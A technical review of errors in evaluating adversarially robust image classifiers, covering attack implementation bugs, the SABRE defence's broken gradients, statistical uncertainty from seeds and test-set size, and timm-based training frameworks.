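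Even weak attacks can score fairly well on optimality, which is a different measure from robust accuracy. Under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, the single-step FGSM attack scores 62.9%, compared with 97.6% for targeted APGD and 97.5% for untargeted APGD. No attack reaches 100%, which supports AutoAttack's approach of combining several.

### One attack, very different scores

APGD's score depends heavily on the implementation. The table compares the original code with the versions in ART and Adversarial Library (AdvLib). The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixel values.

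| Dataset and norm | Higher score | Lower score | Difference in defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | Original, 90.9% | ART, 26% | 1 random start or 5 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | Original, 97.5% | ART, 77.5% | 1 random start or 5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | AdvLib, 95.9% | Original, 36.2% | DLR loss or cross-entropy |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | AdvLib, 97% | Original, 39.1% | DLR loss or cross-entropy |

ART scores low because its extra restarts use up queries at each ε, so the attack runs out of queries before it has tried smaller values. This is a disadvantage under a shared query budget, but it does not mean that ART inflates robust accuracy by 65 points. In an ordinary evaluation, at one ε and without a query limit, five random starts should find at least as many adversarial perturbations as one.

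The choice of loss matters more for ordinary evaluations because it affects the search at any ε. Cinà and colleagues report the different losses alongside the ImageNet gap, and cross-entropy is a likely cause of that gap, given its known weaknesses. The original code does well on CIFAR-10 but badly on ImageNet, so using the inventors' own code for an attack does not guarantee good default settings.

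A more serious failure occurred on the undefended CIFAR-10 network, where TorchAttacks' version of APGD fooled the model on only 5.2% of images under ℓ∞, compared with 100% for the original code. RobustBench lists this network's clean accuracy as 94.78%, so the 5.2% are the images it misclassifies even without an attack. The query counts confirm this, with one forward pass per image and no backward passes, because the attack stopped after checking the label.

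The same code worked normally when it processed one image at a time. Unless AttackBench's wrapper caused the problem, a user who ran it on batches of images would have measured about 95% robust accuracy for a network that has none. The optimality score does not reveal the failure, because the results list it as 66% when it should be zero by definition, so it needs to be read together with the success rate.

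Other bugs are easier to notice because they stop the program. The original code for one attack crashes unless its starting points fool the model on every image, and Foolbox's ℓ0 version of another attack crashes with an indexing error. In their 2025 summary, Cinà and colleagues advise users to audit an attack's code before relying on it.

### SABRE and its four releases

SABRE, a defence by Diallo and Patras, filters each input before an adversarially trained network classifies it. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, accepted it in 2024. Diallo and Patras reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 29% against the previous best defence.

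Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found several signs in the paper that the evaluation had gone wrong:

- Accuracy was about 93% at ε = 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image the same grey.
- On a speech dataset, accuracy was 83.57% without an attack and 95.68% under PGD with 20 steps.
- Accuracy was higher after 100 steps of PGD than after the single step of FGSM.
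- The baseline, ordinary adversarial training, had 30% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3, where earlier work had found more than 90%.

Carlini gave GPT-4, a language model, a checklist for robustness evaluations and screenshots of the paper, and it identified the first two problems.

Diallo and Patras replied that SABRE filters noisier inputs more strongly, which could raise accuracy under attack. They attributed the weak baseline to training with 7 PGD steps instead of 40. They accepted the theory behind the limit at ε = 0.5, but said that no attack is guaranteed to find the harmful changes. That is true, but then the 93% shows only that their attacks failed.

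The cause was in the code. Carlini broke the original release by changing one line, and then did the same to three revised releases.

| Release | Problem | Carlini's change | CIFAR-10 accuracy after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A wrapper replaced a useful gradient | Remove the wrapper | 0% |
| Second | A rounding function had a backward gradient | Add a wrapper | 0% |
| Third | Rounding made the gradient zero | Skip the rounding during the attack | 0% |
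| Fourth | The attack's steps raised accuracy | Reverse the steps | 4% |

The original release of SABRE put its filter in a wrapper that used BPDA, which treated the filter as if it returned its input unchanged. The filter already had a usable gradient, so this weakened the attack. Without the wrapper, MNIST accuracy at ε = 0.3 fell below 5%, and to 0% with 100 PGD steps instead of 7. The wrapper was part of the defence's code, so running more gradient attacks through it could not reveal the problem.

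The second release added a step, not described in the paper, that rounded MNIST pixels to 0 or 1 and CIFAR-10 pixels to one decimal place. The authors wrote their own rounding function to keep the model differentiable, but it subtracted a small multiple of the input from the rounded value. With a multiplier of 0.001, for example, inputs of 0.26 and 0.29 give 0.29974 and 0.29971. The output jumps upwards at each rounding threshold but slopes slightly downwards everywhere else. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so even this tiny slope sends every step in the wrong direction. The attack ran without an error because the function had a gradient almost everywhere.

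Carlini bypassed the faulty gradient by wrapping the rounding function in BPDA. The attack then succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image, although Carlini had to train the model because the authors had not released one. On MNIST, the attack succeeded only 21% of the time. Rounding alone can explain this, because most MNIST pixels are nearly black or white and a change of 0.3 cannot push them across the threshold of 0.5. Earlier work had found a 13% success rate against this kind of rounding without SABRE, so SABRE seems to have added no robustness. With rounding to one decimal place, the attack on MNIST succeeded every time.

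The third release came in late May 2024, with a CIFAR-10 model trained by the authors. One of its roughly 300 changed lines of code rounded the inputs of the filter's denoising network to eight levels. This made the gradient exactly zero, so PGD never moved from its starting point and accuracy appeared to be 90%. Carlini left out the rounding while creating the adversarial examples and restored it for the final test.

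The fourth release, in June, removed all the rounding. Diallo and Patras had earlier said that rounding was a necessary part of SABRE and that they had left it out of the original release by mistake. They now said that the code without it matched their original experiments. When Carlini ran Diallo and Patras's own PGD attack on this release, CIFAR-10 accuracy rose to 100%, whereas the paper had reported 93%. Reversing the attack's steps lowered accuracy to 4%, below the 10% expected from guessing. Carlini did not establish why the gradients pointed the wrong way, and reports that Diallo and Patras were unwilling to check the resulting adversarial examples.

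### An attack that exceeded its limit

Attackers also make mistakes. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2024) reports that an adaptive attack reduced the robust accuracy of a defence by Fort and Lakshminarayanan to nearly zero at ε = 8/255. The defence looks at an image in several noisy resolutions and combines predictions from a network's intermediate layers.

Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, describes trying to reproduce the result with separate code that tracked the size of every change. The results did not match, and the attack's own code showed why. The attack ran PGD for up to 20 rounds. Within each round, PGD correctly kept the image within 8/255 of its starting point, but each new round started from the image that the previous one had already altered. The limit therefore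 applied afresh in every round:

| Rounds | Largest change |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8/255 |
| 2 | 15.8/255 |
| 3 | 23.6/255 |
| 4 | 30.5/255 |
| 20 | up to 160/255 |

After 16 rounds, the total change could reach 128/255, enough to turn any image grey, so the near-zero result said little about the defence.

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues acknowledged the error within days of its discovery in December 2024. Their revised paper reports that, on 100 test images, a corrected attack lowers robust accuracy from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100 and from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10. Their original near-zero figures were wrong, but they were right that the version they attacked is far less robust than standard attacks had suggested.

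Fort objects that they attacked only a demonstration version. A stronger model, which combines all 54 layers of a ResNet-152, kept a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 when the attack stayed within its limit. The two results are compatible because the models differ and, with only 100 images, a measured 14% could reflect a true value from about 8% to 22%. The defence may therefore be somewhat robust, but both figures are upper bounds and well below the 42.66% that RobustBench lists for an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-100.

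Fort also argues that some successful attacks should not count as failures of the model. At a lecture, most of the audience labelled an altered picture of a house as a road and one of the sea as a mountain, as the model had. The audience saw only two images and chose from a short list of labels, so this is weak evidence about how often people would agree with the model. The result fits Bartoldson and colleagues' finding that some attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer match their original labels.

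### Errors that spread through shared code

A bug can affect many papers if researchers build new methods on faulty code. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) reports an example in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to choose actions that earn rewards. Here, the attacker makes small changes to the agent's observations, such as the joint positions of a simulated robot.

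The bug was in the code for SA-Reg, a training method that penalises an agent for changing its behaviour when its observation changes slightly. At each training step, SA-Reg searches for the altered observation s̃ that changes the agent's behaviour the most. One way to search is stochastic Gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to gradient steps:

$$\tilde s_{k+1}=\Pi\Big(\tilde s_k+\eta\,\nabla R(\tilde s_k)+\sqrt{2\eta/\beta}\;\zeta\Big)$$

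Here R measures the change in behaviour, η is the step size, ζ is random noise, β controls the amount of noise, and Π keeps the observation within the budget. The search starts from the unaltered observation, where R is at its minimum of zero, so the gradient is also zero. Without the noise, the search would not move from this point.

SA-Reg's code scaled the noise incorrectly, so the noise almost vanished when the steps were small. The steps are smallest early in training because the method increases ε gradually and ties the step size to it. During that period, the search could hardly leave its starting point, and the penalty would have been close to zero no matter how fragile the agent was.

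Later projects inherited the bug. The code for a method called SA-ATLA builds on SA-Reg's, and the code for WocaR-RL builds on SA-ATLA's, with several methods mixed in one file. It is unclear how much the bug changed published scores. It affects only agents that train with SGLD, and SA-Reg can use provable bounds on the network's outputs instead. In the affected agents it weakens the defence, so a later method could look better than SA-Reg partly because the baseline had trained badly.

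Andam and colleagues also found code that did not match the papers. The code for the Radial method trains with a different loss from the published one, and WocaR-RL's code leaves out the weights meant to emphasise critical situations. Their own library, advrl, puts each method in a separate file and saves the settings, random seeds and exact command for each run. Separate files stop one method's bugs from spreading to others, but rewriting every method can introduce new differences, as AttackBench shows for attacks. Andam and colleagues also use advrl to compare their own method with its rivals, so independent checks of the rewritten baselines would be useful.

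Even a benchmark that treats every model the same way can rank them wrongly. RobustBench has a leaderboard for ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added noise, blur, fog and similar damage. Until May 2022, its code enlarged each image to 256 × 256 pixels and then kept the central 224 × 224. The images were already 224 × 224, so the code needlessly resampled them and discarded about 23% of the picture for every model. Croce and colleagues report that fixing this changed the order of the top two entries, so the cropping had not affected all models equally.

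### Simple checks

None of these errors requires a sophisticated test to detect.

| Error | Check |
|---|---|
| Different default settings | Print the settings and run two implementations with the same ones |
| Attack that stops at once | Count queries and compare robust accuracy with clean accuracy |
| Hidden, zero or reversed gradient | Raise ε to 0.5 or more, and try an attack without gradients |
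| Badly trained baseline | Compare its accuracy with published results |
| Attack that exceeds its budget | Compare the saved adversarial examples with the original images |
| Search that never starts | Record its objective before and after the search |
| Needless resizing | Print the image size before and after preprocessing |

The check that an attack stayed within its perturbation budget has to compare the adversarial examples with the original test images. In the attack on Fort's defence, a check inside the PGD function would have passed in every round, because the function used the already altered image as its reference. Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues now recommend a separate script that reads the saved adversarial examples. AutoAttack prints the largest change at the end of a run (0.03137, or 8/255, in the RobustBench tutorial), along with the range of pixel values and whether any are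 invalid.

Raising ε tests for the opposite problem, an attack that is too weak. At ε = 1, the attacker can replace an image with any other, so accuracy should be zero for any classifier that uses more than one label. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of adversarial attacks on voting systems, ran this test on a small ResNet-20. PGD, APGD and a momentum-based attack all failed to reduce accuracy to zero with cross-entropy loss, and one network had 16% accuracy under the momentum attack. The researchers concluded that the gradients were misleading the attacks and concentrated on improving APGD.

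Diallo and Patras argued that attacks that don't use gradients were outside SABRE's threat model, but Carlini pointed out that an attacker who can compute gradients can also choose not to use them.

An attack can pass the test at large ε and still be weak at the ε used to report robustness. In AttackBench, FGSM made one robust network misclassify every image when there was no limit on the size of the change, but its optimality score was only 62.1%. An attack that exceeds its budget will usually pass too, because it can find harmful changes more easily than a valid attack can. An evaluation therefore needs separate checks for attacks that are too weak and attacks that exceed their budget.

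## Random seeds, test set size and choice of checkpoint

Repeating an experiment rarely gives the same robust accuracy, even with a correct attack and identical settings. The attack contains random steps, the test set is a sample of the images a model might face, and every training run produces a different network. The amount of variation differs greatly among these three sources.

| Source | What changes | Typical standard deviation |
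|---|---|---|
| Attack | Random starting points and search steps | Up to 0.02 points |
| Test sample | Which 10,000 images make up the test set | 0.5 points at 50% robust accuracy |
| Training | Starting weights, image order, augmentation | 0.1 to 0.4 points for stable methods |

### Randomness in the attack and the software

Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack with four random seeds on each of four models and found standard deviations between 0.000 and 0.018 percentage points. One CIFAR-10 test image accounts for 0.01 points, so another seed typically changes the result by an image or two. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack* (2021) reports similar stability for an attack that learns its own update rule. On each of four defences, four runs gave results within 0.02 points of each other.

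Software versions can matter more than the attack's seed. When Croce and colleagues added ImageNet to RobustBench, they noticed that a model's clean accuracy varied by up to 0.16 percentage points, or eight of 5,000 images, between versions of PyTorch and its image library, torchvision. They suspected that the versions resize images slightly differently, and pinned the versions.

### Sampling error

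Suppose a model withstands the attack on a share p of all the images that the test set could have contained. Each test image then scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and such a score has variance p(1 − p). Robust accuracy is the average of n of these scores. If the images are independent draws, the variance of the average is n times smaller, so its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

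About 95% of randomly drawn test sets give a measured robust accuracy within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. At 50% robust accuracy and with 10,000 test examples, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about ±1.0 point.

| Test images | 95% interval at 50% robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10,000 (the full CIFAR-10 test set) | ±1.0 |
| 5,000 (RobustBench's ImageNet sample) | ±1.4 |
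| 1,000 | ±3.1 |
| 512 | ±4.3 |
| 100 | ±9.8 |

The interval's width changes slowly with accuracy. With 10,000 images, it is still ±0.9 points at 30% or 70% accuracy. It covers only the error from the choice of images, not the error from a weak attack.

Researchers use small test samples because strong attacks are slow. Croce and colleagues needed 11.8 hours on one graphics card to run AutoAttack against a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) proposes a much slower defence, which uses a diffusion model to clean each image before it is classified, and tests it on 512 random images. The paper also compares existing models' robust accuracy on this sample with their RobustBench figures. Most differ by less than 1.5 points and the ranking stays the same, which the paper takes as evidence that 512 images are enough.

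Comparing models on the sample is reasonable when the differences are large but not when they are small. One ResNet-50 scored 31.06% on the sample and 29.22% on RobustBench, while another scored 26.95% and 26.24%. The gap between the two models was 4.1 points on the sample and 3.0 on RobustBench.

### Comparing two models on the same images

Two models are usually tested on the same images, and an image that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. If a sample happens to contain many hard images, both scores fall and the gap between them changes much less. Checking whether the models' confidence intervals overlap ignores this correlation and so overstates the noise in the gap.

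Take two models that an attack leaves with these results on 10,000 images:

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 4,900 | 400 |
| Model A wrong | 330 | 4,370 |

Model A has 53.0% robust accuracy and model B has 52.3%. Under the formula for independent samples, the 0.7-point gap has a standard error of about 0.7 points. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives a z of 1.0, below the 1.96 usually required for statistical significance.

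McNemar's test uses only the 730 images on which the models disagree. If the models were equally robust, each of these images would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. Model A would then win about 365 of them, with a standard deviation of √730/2, or 13.5. It actually won 400, which is 35 more than expected, so z is 35/13.5 = 2.6. With b and c as the two counts of disagreement, the general formula is

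$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}=\frac{400-330}{\sqrt{730}}\approx 2.6$$

A gap this large would arise about 1% of the time if the models were equally robust. The 95% interval for the gap is about 0.2 to 1.2 points, so model A is probably better, but perhaps only slightly.

This test depends on how many images each model gets right that the other gets wrong, which the two accuracies don't show. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (Raschka, 2018) gives two examples in which one model scores 99.7% and the other 99.6% on 10,000 images. In the first, the models disagree on 12 images and the better model is right on 11 of them, so the difference is significant. In the second, they disagree on 40 and the better model is right on 25, so the difference is not significant. Readers can run the test only if researchers publish which images each model got right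 under attack.

Small test sets often miss real differences, even with a paired test. If the same two models were tested on 1,000 images and disagreed in the same proportions, the counts would be 40 and 33 and z would be only 0.8. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) gives an example in which McNemar's test would detect a real improvement only about 25% of the time with 500 test items, but nearly 80% of the time with 2,000.

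Testing many models creates the opposite problem. Twenty comparisons between equally good models will produce one "significant" result on average at the usual 5% threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. With twenty comparisons, the threshold would be 0.25%, and the 0.7-point gap would no longer count as significant.

McNemar's test compares two trained networks, not two training methods. If model A came from a lucky run, the test may correctly find that A beats B even though A's method is no better. *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) found that, of five tests, only McNemar's had an acceptable rate of false positives for algorithms that researchers can run only once. For algorithms they can run ten times, the paper recommends a test that splits the data in half five times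 and trains on each half, because it directly measures how much results vary with the training set. This is rarely practical for adversarial training, where ten runs take a lot of compute and halving the data would itself lower robust accuracy. Researchers usually train on the same data with several seeds instead.

### Retraining with another seed

A seed is the number that initialises a program's random number generator. In adversarial training, it determines the starting weights, the order of the images, their random crops and flips, and the starting points of the training attack. These results show how much robust accuracy varied between seeds on CIFAR-10:

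| Method (all WRN-28-10) | ε | Runs | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 8/255 | 10 | 50.80% ± 0.23 |
| PGD-AT with extra real images | 8/255 | 10 | 58.41% ± 0.25 |
| N-FGSM | 2/255 | 3 | 73.14% ± 0.68 |
| N-FGSM | 10/255 | 3 | 22.50% ± 0.89 |
| lᵖ-FGSM | 10/255 | 3 | 25.89% ± 0.59 |

The first two rows come from Gowal and colleagues, and the others from *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), which tests methods that train with single-step attacks. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) also trained with five seeds and found that clean and robust accuracy were fairly stable across them for standard adversarial training and its own method. The main exceptions to this stability are single-step methods that sometimes collapse during training, such as ELLE in Pan and Yao's benchmark.

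A standard deviation of 0.23 points is small, but many claimed improvements are also small. If two methods are equally good and each is trained once, the gap between them has a standard deviation of 0.23 × √2, or 0.33 points, so chance could easily produce gaps of up to about 0.6 points. With five runs per method, an average lead of a little over 0.3 points would be statistically significant. The 3.4-point lead of lᵖ-FGSM over N-FGSM at 10/255 is more than five times its standard error, so lucky seeds are unlikely to explain it, even with three runs each.

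Three runs give only a rough idea of the spread. If results follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half the measured value to six times it. A method with a reported spread of 0.1 points over three runs may not be more stable than one with 0.3.

Keeping the best run also distorts comparisons. With a standard deviation of 0.23 points, the best of ten equally good runs will score about 0.35 points above the average. Ordinary training has the same problem. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (Picard, 2021) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 500 seeds and found that accuracies around 90.5% and 91.0% were equally common, so a half-point difference could come from the seed alone.

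### Whether a lucky network is a better network

A network that scores well because of its seed may be no better on other test images. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 small networks on CIFAR-10 with the same settings and different seeds, without adversarial training. Their clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best and worst differed by 1.4 points. When Jordan split the test set in half, the top quarter of networks on one half scored only 0.02 points above average on the other.

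This is because the networks made nearly independent errors. Each got a different set of borderline images right, and some got a few more than others by chance. Jordan estimated that with unlimited test images, the standard deviation between networks would be only 0.03 points. Rerunning ordinary training and keeping the best network would therefore raise the published score but hardly improve the model.

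It is unclear whether this holds for adversarial training. Jordan found two exceptions: some networks really were better than others when training was unstable, and when the test images differed in kind from the training images. Robustness that training does not aim for may be another exception. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST in the ordinary way and tried to prove, for 100 images each, that no change within ε = 0.007 could alter the label. The standard deviation across networks was 0.06 points for clean accuracy and 28.9 points for the share of images with a proof. Networks with more proofs on one half of the images also tended to have more on the other half, with a correlation above 0.96, so these differences were real. The correlation was much weaker on photographs of frost on Mars.

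These results show that similar clean accuracy is no evidence of similar robustness. After adversarial training, however, repeated measurements show that robust accuracy varies by far less than tens of points.

Using the same seed for two methods does not remove the variation either. Jordan confirmed an earlier finding that changing a single bit in the starting weights can produce as much variation as changing the seed, although this depends on how long training lasts. Any change to the training method will have at least as large an effect, so the random variation in two methods' results is unrelated even when they share a seed.

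### How often papers report the variation

Papers report statistical uncertainty inconsistently. *NIPS - Not Even Wrong?* (2018), a review of machine-learning papers, found that 32% gave confidence intervals and 3% formally tested their new algorithm against a suitable baseline. Le and Cao checked 11 papers on certified robustness, published from 2019 to 2026, and found no confidence intervals. There seem to be no similar counts for adversarial training, but practice varies widely between papers. *Make Some Noise* (2022), which introduced N-FGSM, gives standard deviations for all its results. Zimmerli and colleagues answered "No" when a conference checklist asked whether they reported error bars or other information on statistical significance.

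Variation between seeds tends to go unmeasured on the largest datasets, where the results matter most to practitioners, partly because repeated runs take a lot of compute. *SORA* (2026), which proposes a fast training method, uses three seeds for every dataset except ImageNet-100, where the available compute allowed only one run.

### Choosing a checkpoint

Researchers save many checkpoints during training and report one. If they choose the one with the best robust accuracy on the test set, they partly select for luck. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally robust, but their test scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The best will score about 0.3 points above the average, and that advantage would disappear on new images. Neighbouring checkpoints make similar errors, so the inflation is often smaller in practice.

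Rice and colleagues point out that choosing a checkpoint by its performance on the test set leaks information from that set, and that the published result for TRADES depended on this practice. The remedy is to set aside some training images, choose the checkpoint that does best on them, and use the test set only once. When they did this with 1,000 held-out images, their result was only 0.2 points worse. Gowal and colleagues also chose checkpoints using 1,024 separate images.

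A sample of 1,000 images is too small to measure robust accuracy precisely, but it is enough for choosing a checkpoint. All the checkpoints are tested on the same images, so much of the sampling error cancels out when comparing them. Checkpoints too close to separate are nearly equal in quality, so choosing the wrong one makes little difference.

Holding out more images can lower robust accuracy because fewer remain for training. *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* (2023) reports 55.83% accuracy under PGD-10 with 1,000 held-out images and 54.58% with 8,000. The choice of images to hold out matters less. Three random selections gave accuracies between 52.01% and 52.36% under a different attack, a range that ordinary variation between seeds could explain.

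Whether a paper reports the best or the last checkpoint usually matters far more than how it finds the best one. Robust overfitting cost up to 22.8 points in the ℓ∞ experiments of Rice and colleagues. Under ℓ2 attacks, the gap varied even more between datasets:

| Dataset | Best checkpoint | Average of last five epochs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 74.8% | 73.6% | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 2.7 |
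| CIFAR-100 | 43.2% | 37.5% | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | 37.0% | 5.2% | 31.8 |

A large gap between the best and last checkpoints can come from fluctuation between epochs as well as from overfitting. When Rice and colleagues added extra images to CIFAR-10 training, robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks peaked at 59.8% but averaged 52.9% over the last five epochs. They attribute most of this gap to large swings from one epoch to the next, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. These swings are too large to be sampling error on 10,000 test images, so some checkpoints were much more robust than others. When accuracy varies this much, taking the last checkpoint is close to picking one at random, and choosing one with a held-out set can change the result by several points.

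## Training frameworks built on timm

Different seeds explain only small gaps between two runs of the same code. The gap can be much larger when two teams each write their own code for the same recipe, because a written recipe leaves many small decisions open. Shared training code settles those decisions once for every model. On ImageNet, a common foundation is timm (PyTorch Image Models), an open library that Ross Wightman started in 2019 and Hugging Face now maintains. Its GitHub page had about 35,000 stars and 69 releases in July 2025.

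### What timm supplies

*PyTorch Image Models* covers nearly everything needed to train an ordinary image classifier.

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Model registry | Builds a network from its name, so a ResNet and a transformer can share one training script |
| Pretrained weights | Give fine-tuning a starting point |
| Augmentation | Crops, flips, RandAugment, Mixup, CutMix and random erasing |
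| Optimisers and schedules | SGD, AdamW and many others, with stepped or cosine learning rates and warm-up |
| Weight averaging | Keeps a running average of the weights |
| Mixed precision | Does much of the arithmetic in 16-bit numbers to save time and memory |
| Distributed training | Splits each batch across several graphics cards |

One command sets all of this. An example from Hugging Face trains a ResNet variant on four GPUs for 150 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.4 and a batch size of 256 per GPU, so each update uses 1,024 images. On eight GPUs, the same command would use 2,048 images per update with the learning rate still at 0.4. Pang and colleagues found that using large batches without scaling the learning rate can lower robust accuracy by several points.

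Weight averaging poses a similar problem because the same decay can cover different numbers of epochs on different datasets. With a decay of 0.9999, a common value in timm scripts, each update keeps 99.99% of the old average and adds 0.01% of the current weights, so the average reaches back about 10,000 updates. That is about 8 epochs on ImageNet with batches of 1,024 and about 26 epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128.

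An architecture's name does not identify its pretrained weights, because timm often has several versions trained with different recipes. According to Hugging Face's *HParams* page, most versions have a tag that roughly indicates the recipe. For example, "a1h" indicates a recipe with the LAMB optimiser and a cosine schedule. Wightman did not record the settings of every run, so nobody can exactly repeat the training behind some of these weights.

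### One adversarial training step

An adversarial training framework adds an attack to timm's training loop and changes several steps around it. In this pseudocode, `model` normalises its input in its first layer.

```
for images, labels in loader:                   # A  pixel values from 0 to 1
    eps = 4/255 * min(1, epoch / warmup)        # B
    set_mode(model, attack_mode)                # C  train or eval
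    delta = uniform_noise(-eps, eps)            # D
    repeat K times:                             # E
        loss  = attack_loss(model(images + delta), labels)
        delta = delta + alpha * sign(gradient(loss, delta))     # F
        delta = clip(delta, -eps, eps)
        delta = clip(images + delta, 0, 1) - images
    set_mode(model, train)
    loss = training_loss(model(images + delta), labels)
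    update(model, loss)                         # G
    update(average, model)                      # H
at the end of each epoch:
    score = PGD accuracy of average on held-out images          # I
    save average if score is the best so far
```

At each marked line, two programs can differ without either of them reporting an error.

| Line | Possible difference |
|---|---|
| A | Image decoder, resizing method, augmentation, normalisation in the loader |
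| B | Whether ε rises gradually or starts at its full value |
| C | Batch normalisation mode, and whether dropout is on during the attack |
| D | Start from noise or from the unaltered image |
| E | Number of steps, step size and loss |
| F | Small gradients that 16-bit arithmetic rounds to zero |
| G | Batch size per card, and which weights the decay applies to |
| H | Averaging rate, and whether the evaluation uses the average |
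| I | Clean or robust accuracy, on held-out or test images |

Normalisation is probably the easiest to get wrong. timm's loader normally subtracts the average colour from each image and divides by the standard deviation, which for the red channel of ImageNet is 0.229. If the attack then adds 4/255 to the normalised value, the red pixel changes by only 0.229 × 4/255, or about 0.9/255, so the network trains against less than a quarter of the intended budget. The attack's final clip to the range from 0 to 1 would also destroy most of the picture, because normalised values run from about −2.1 to 2.6. Moving normalisation into the model solves both problems and lets AutoAttack work on ordinary pixel values.

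Mixed precision can weaken the attack in a different way, by rounding small gradients to zero. The attack leaves any pixel with a zero gradient unchanged. The smallest positive number in the usual 16-bit format is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. To keep small weight gradients from rounding to zero, training code multiplies the loss by a large constant before computing them, but an attack that computes its own gradients doesn't get this protection automatically. Averaging the loss over a batch of 1,024 makes the problem worse because it divides each image's gradient by 1,024.

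Two teams can report the same weight decay but apply it to different parameters. By default, timm exempts biases and normalisation parameters, while PyTorch's own optimisers apply the decay to every parameter they receive.

Image loading also affects accuracy. *Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) tested networks with different image decoders and resizing methods. The clean accuracy of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 16 × 16 pixel patches, had a standard deviation of 0.65 points across the combinations.

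Debenedetti and colleagues adapted timm's training script for their light recipe and ran it on Google's TPU chips. A bug in the software for those chips forced them to keep batch normalisation in train mode during the attack. They expected this to have little effect on robustness, which is consistent with the small differences that Pang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10. The bug could affect their main transformer, XCiT, because it has batch normalisation between some of its convolutions. Standard vision transformers use layer normalisation, which works the same way in both modes.

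The number of attack steps had a larger effect. Debenedetti and colleagues trained most of their networks with a single FGSM step. Trained this way, their largest network, XCiT-L12, reached 43.78% under AutoAttack, below the 45.24% of the smaller XCiT-M12. Training with two steps raised XCiT-L12 to 47.60%. PGD-10 had not revealed the problem, because the one-step XCiT-L12 scored 52.22% under it and XCiT-M12 scored 51.50%. Clean accuracy, which timm's own script uses by default to select the best checkpoint, would be an even worse guide.

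### EasyRobust

*EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a toolkit for training and testing robust classifiers that depends only on PyTorch and timm. It has six components: attacks, augmentations, optimisers, modules (special normalisation and pooling layers), benchmarks and models. The attacks are PGD and those that make up AutoAttack. Of the toolkit's 27 methods for improving robustness, 22 target only natural changes such as blur or unfamiliar styles. The other five target adversarial attacks and include plain adversarial training but not TRADES, so EasyRobust is more useful for comparing architectures than for comparing defences.

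In the *EasyRobust* repository of Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022), every training method is a modified copy of one basic script, so comparing a method's script with the original line by line shows which settings the method changes. The benchmark tool accepts the name of any timm architecture and a file of weights.

EasyRobust has separate default recipes for convolutional networks and transformers.

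| Setting | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 90 | 300 |
| Batch size | 256 | 1,024 |
| Optimiser | SGD with momentum | AdamW |
| Learning rate | 0.1, cut tenfold at epochs 30 and 60 | 0.001, with warm-up and cosine decay |
| Weight decay | 0.0004 | 0.05 |
| Augmentation | Crops and flips | RandAugment, colour jitter, CutOut, CutMix, Mixup |
| Label smoothing | None | 0.1 |
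| Weight averaging | Not in the recipe | Yes |

For adversarial training, Mao and colleagues remove RandAugment and CutOut from the transformer recipe. Neither recipe gives the number or size of the training attack's steps, so readers have to find them in the code.

The next table lists some of their ImageNet results at ε = 4/255. Clean accuracy is measured on all 50,000 validation images, and AutoAttack accuracy on the 5,000 that RobustBench uses.

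| Network | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-B (transformer) | 75.05% | 47.42% |
| Swin-S (transformer) | 73.41% | 46.76% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 70.64% | 43.04% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 67.65% | 41.72% |
| ResNet-101 | 69.51% | 41.04% |
| ViT-S/16 (transformer) | 66.43% | 39.20% |
| SE-ResNet-101 | 71.11% | 37.18% |
| ResNet-50 | 65.1% | 34.9% |
| SE-ResNet-50 | 66.68% | 33.56% |
| VGG13 | 49.14% | 23.08% |

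Comparisons among the convolutional networks are the most reliable because these networks share a training recipe. Squeeze-and-excitation modules (the "SE" in two of the names) rescale a network's internal channels. They raised clean accuracy by 1.6 points on both ResNets but lowered robust accuracy by 1.3 points on ResNet-50 and 3.9 points on ResNet-101.

Mao and colleagues conclude that transformers are more robust than convolutional networks. The five highest entries in their full table are all transformers, and ViT-S/16 beats the similarly sized ResNet-50 by 4.3 points. But the transformers trained for more than three times as many epochs and used weight averaging, so it is unclear from the table how much of the lead comes from the architecture.

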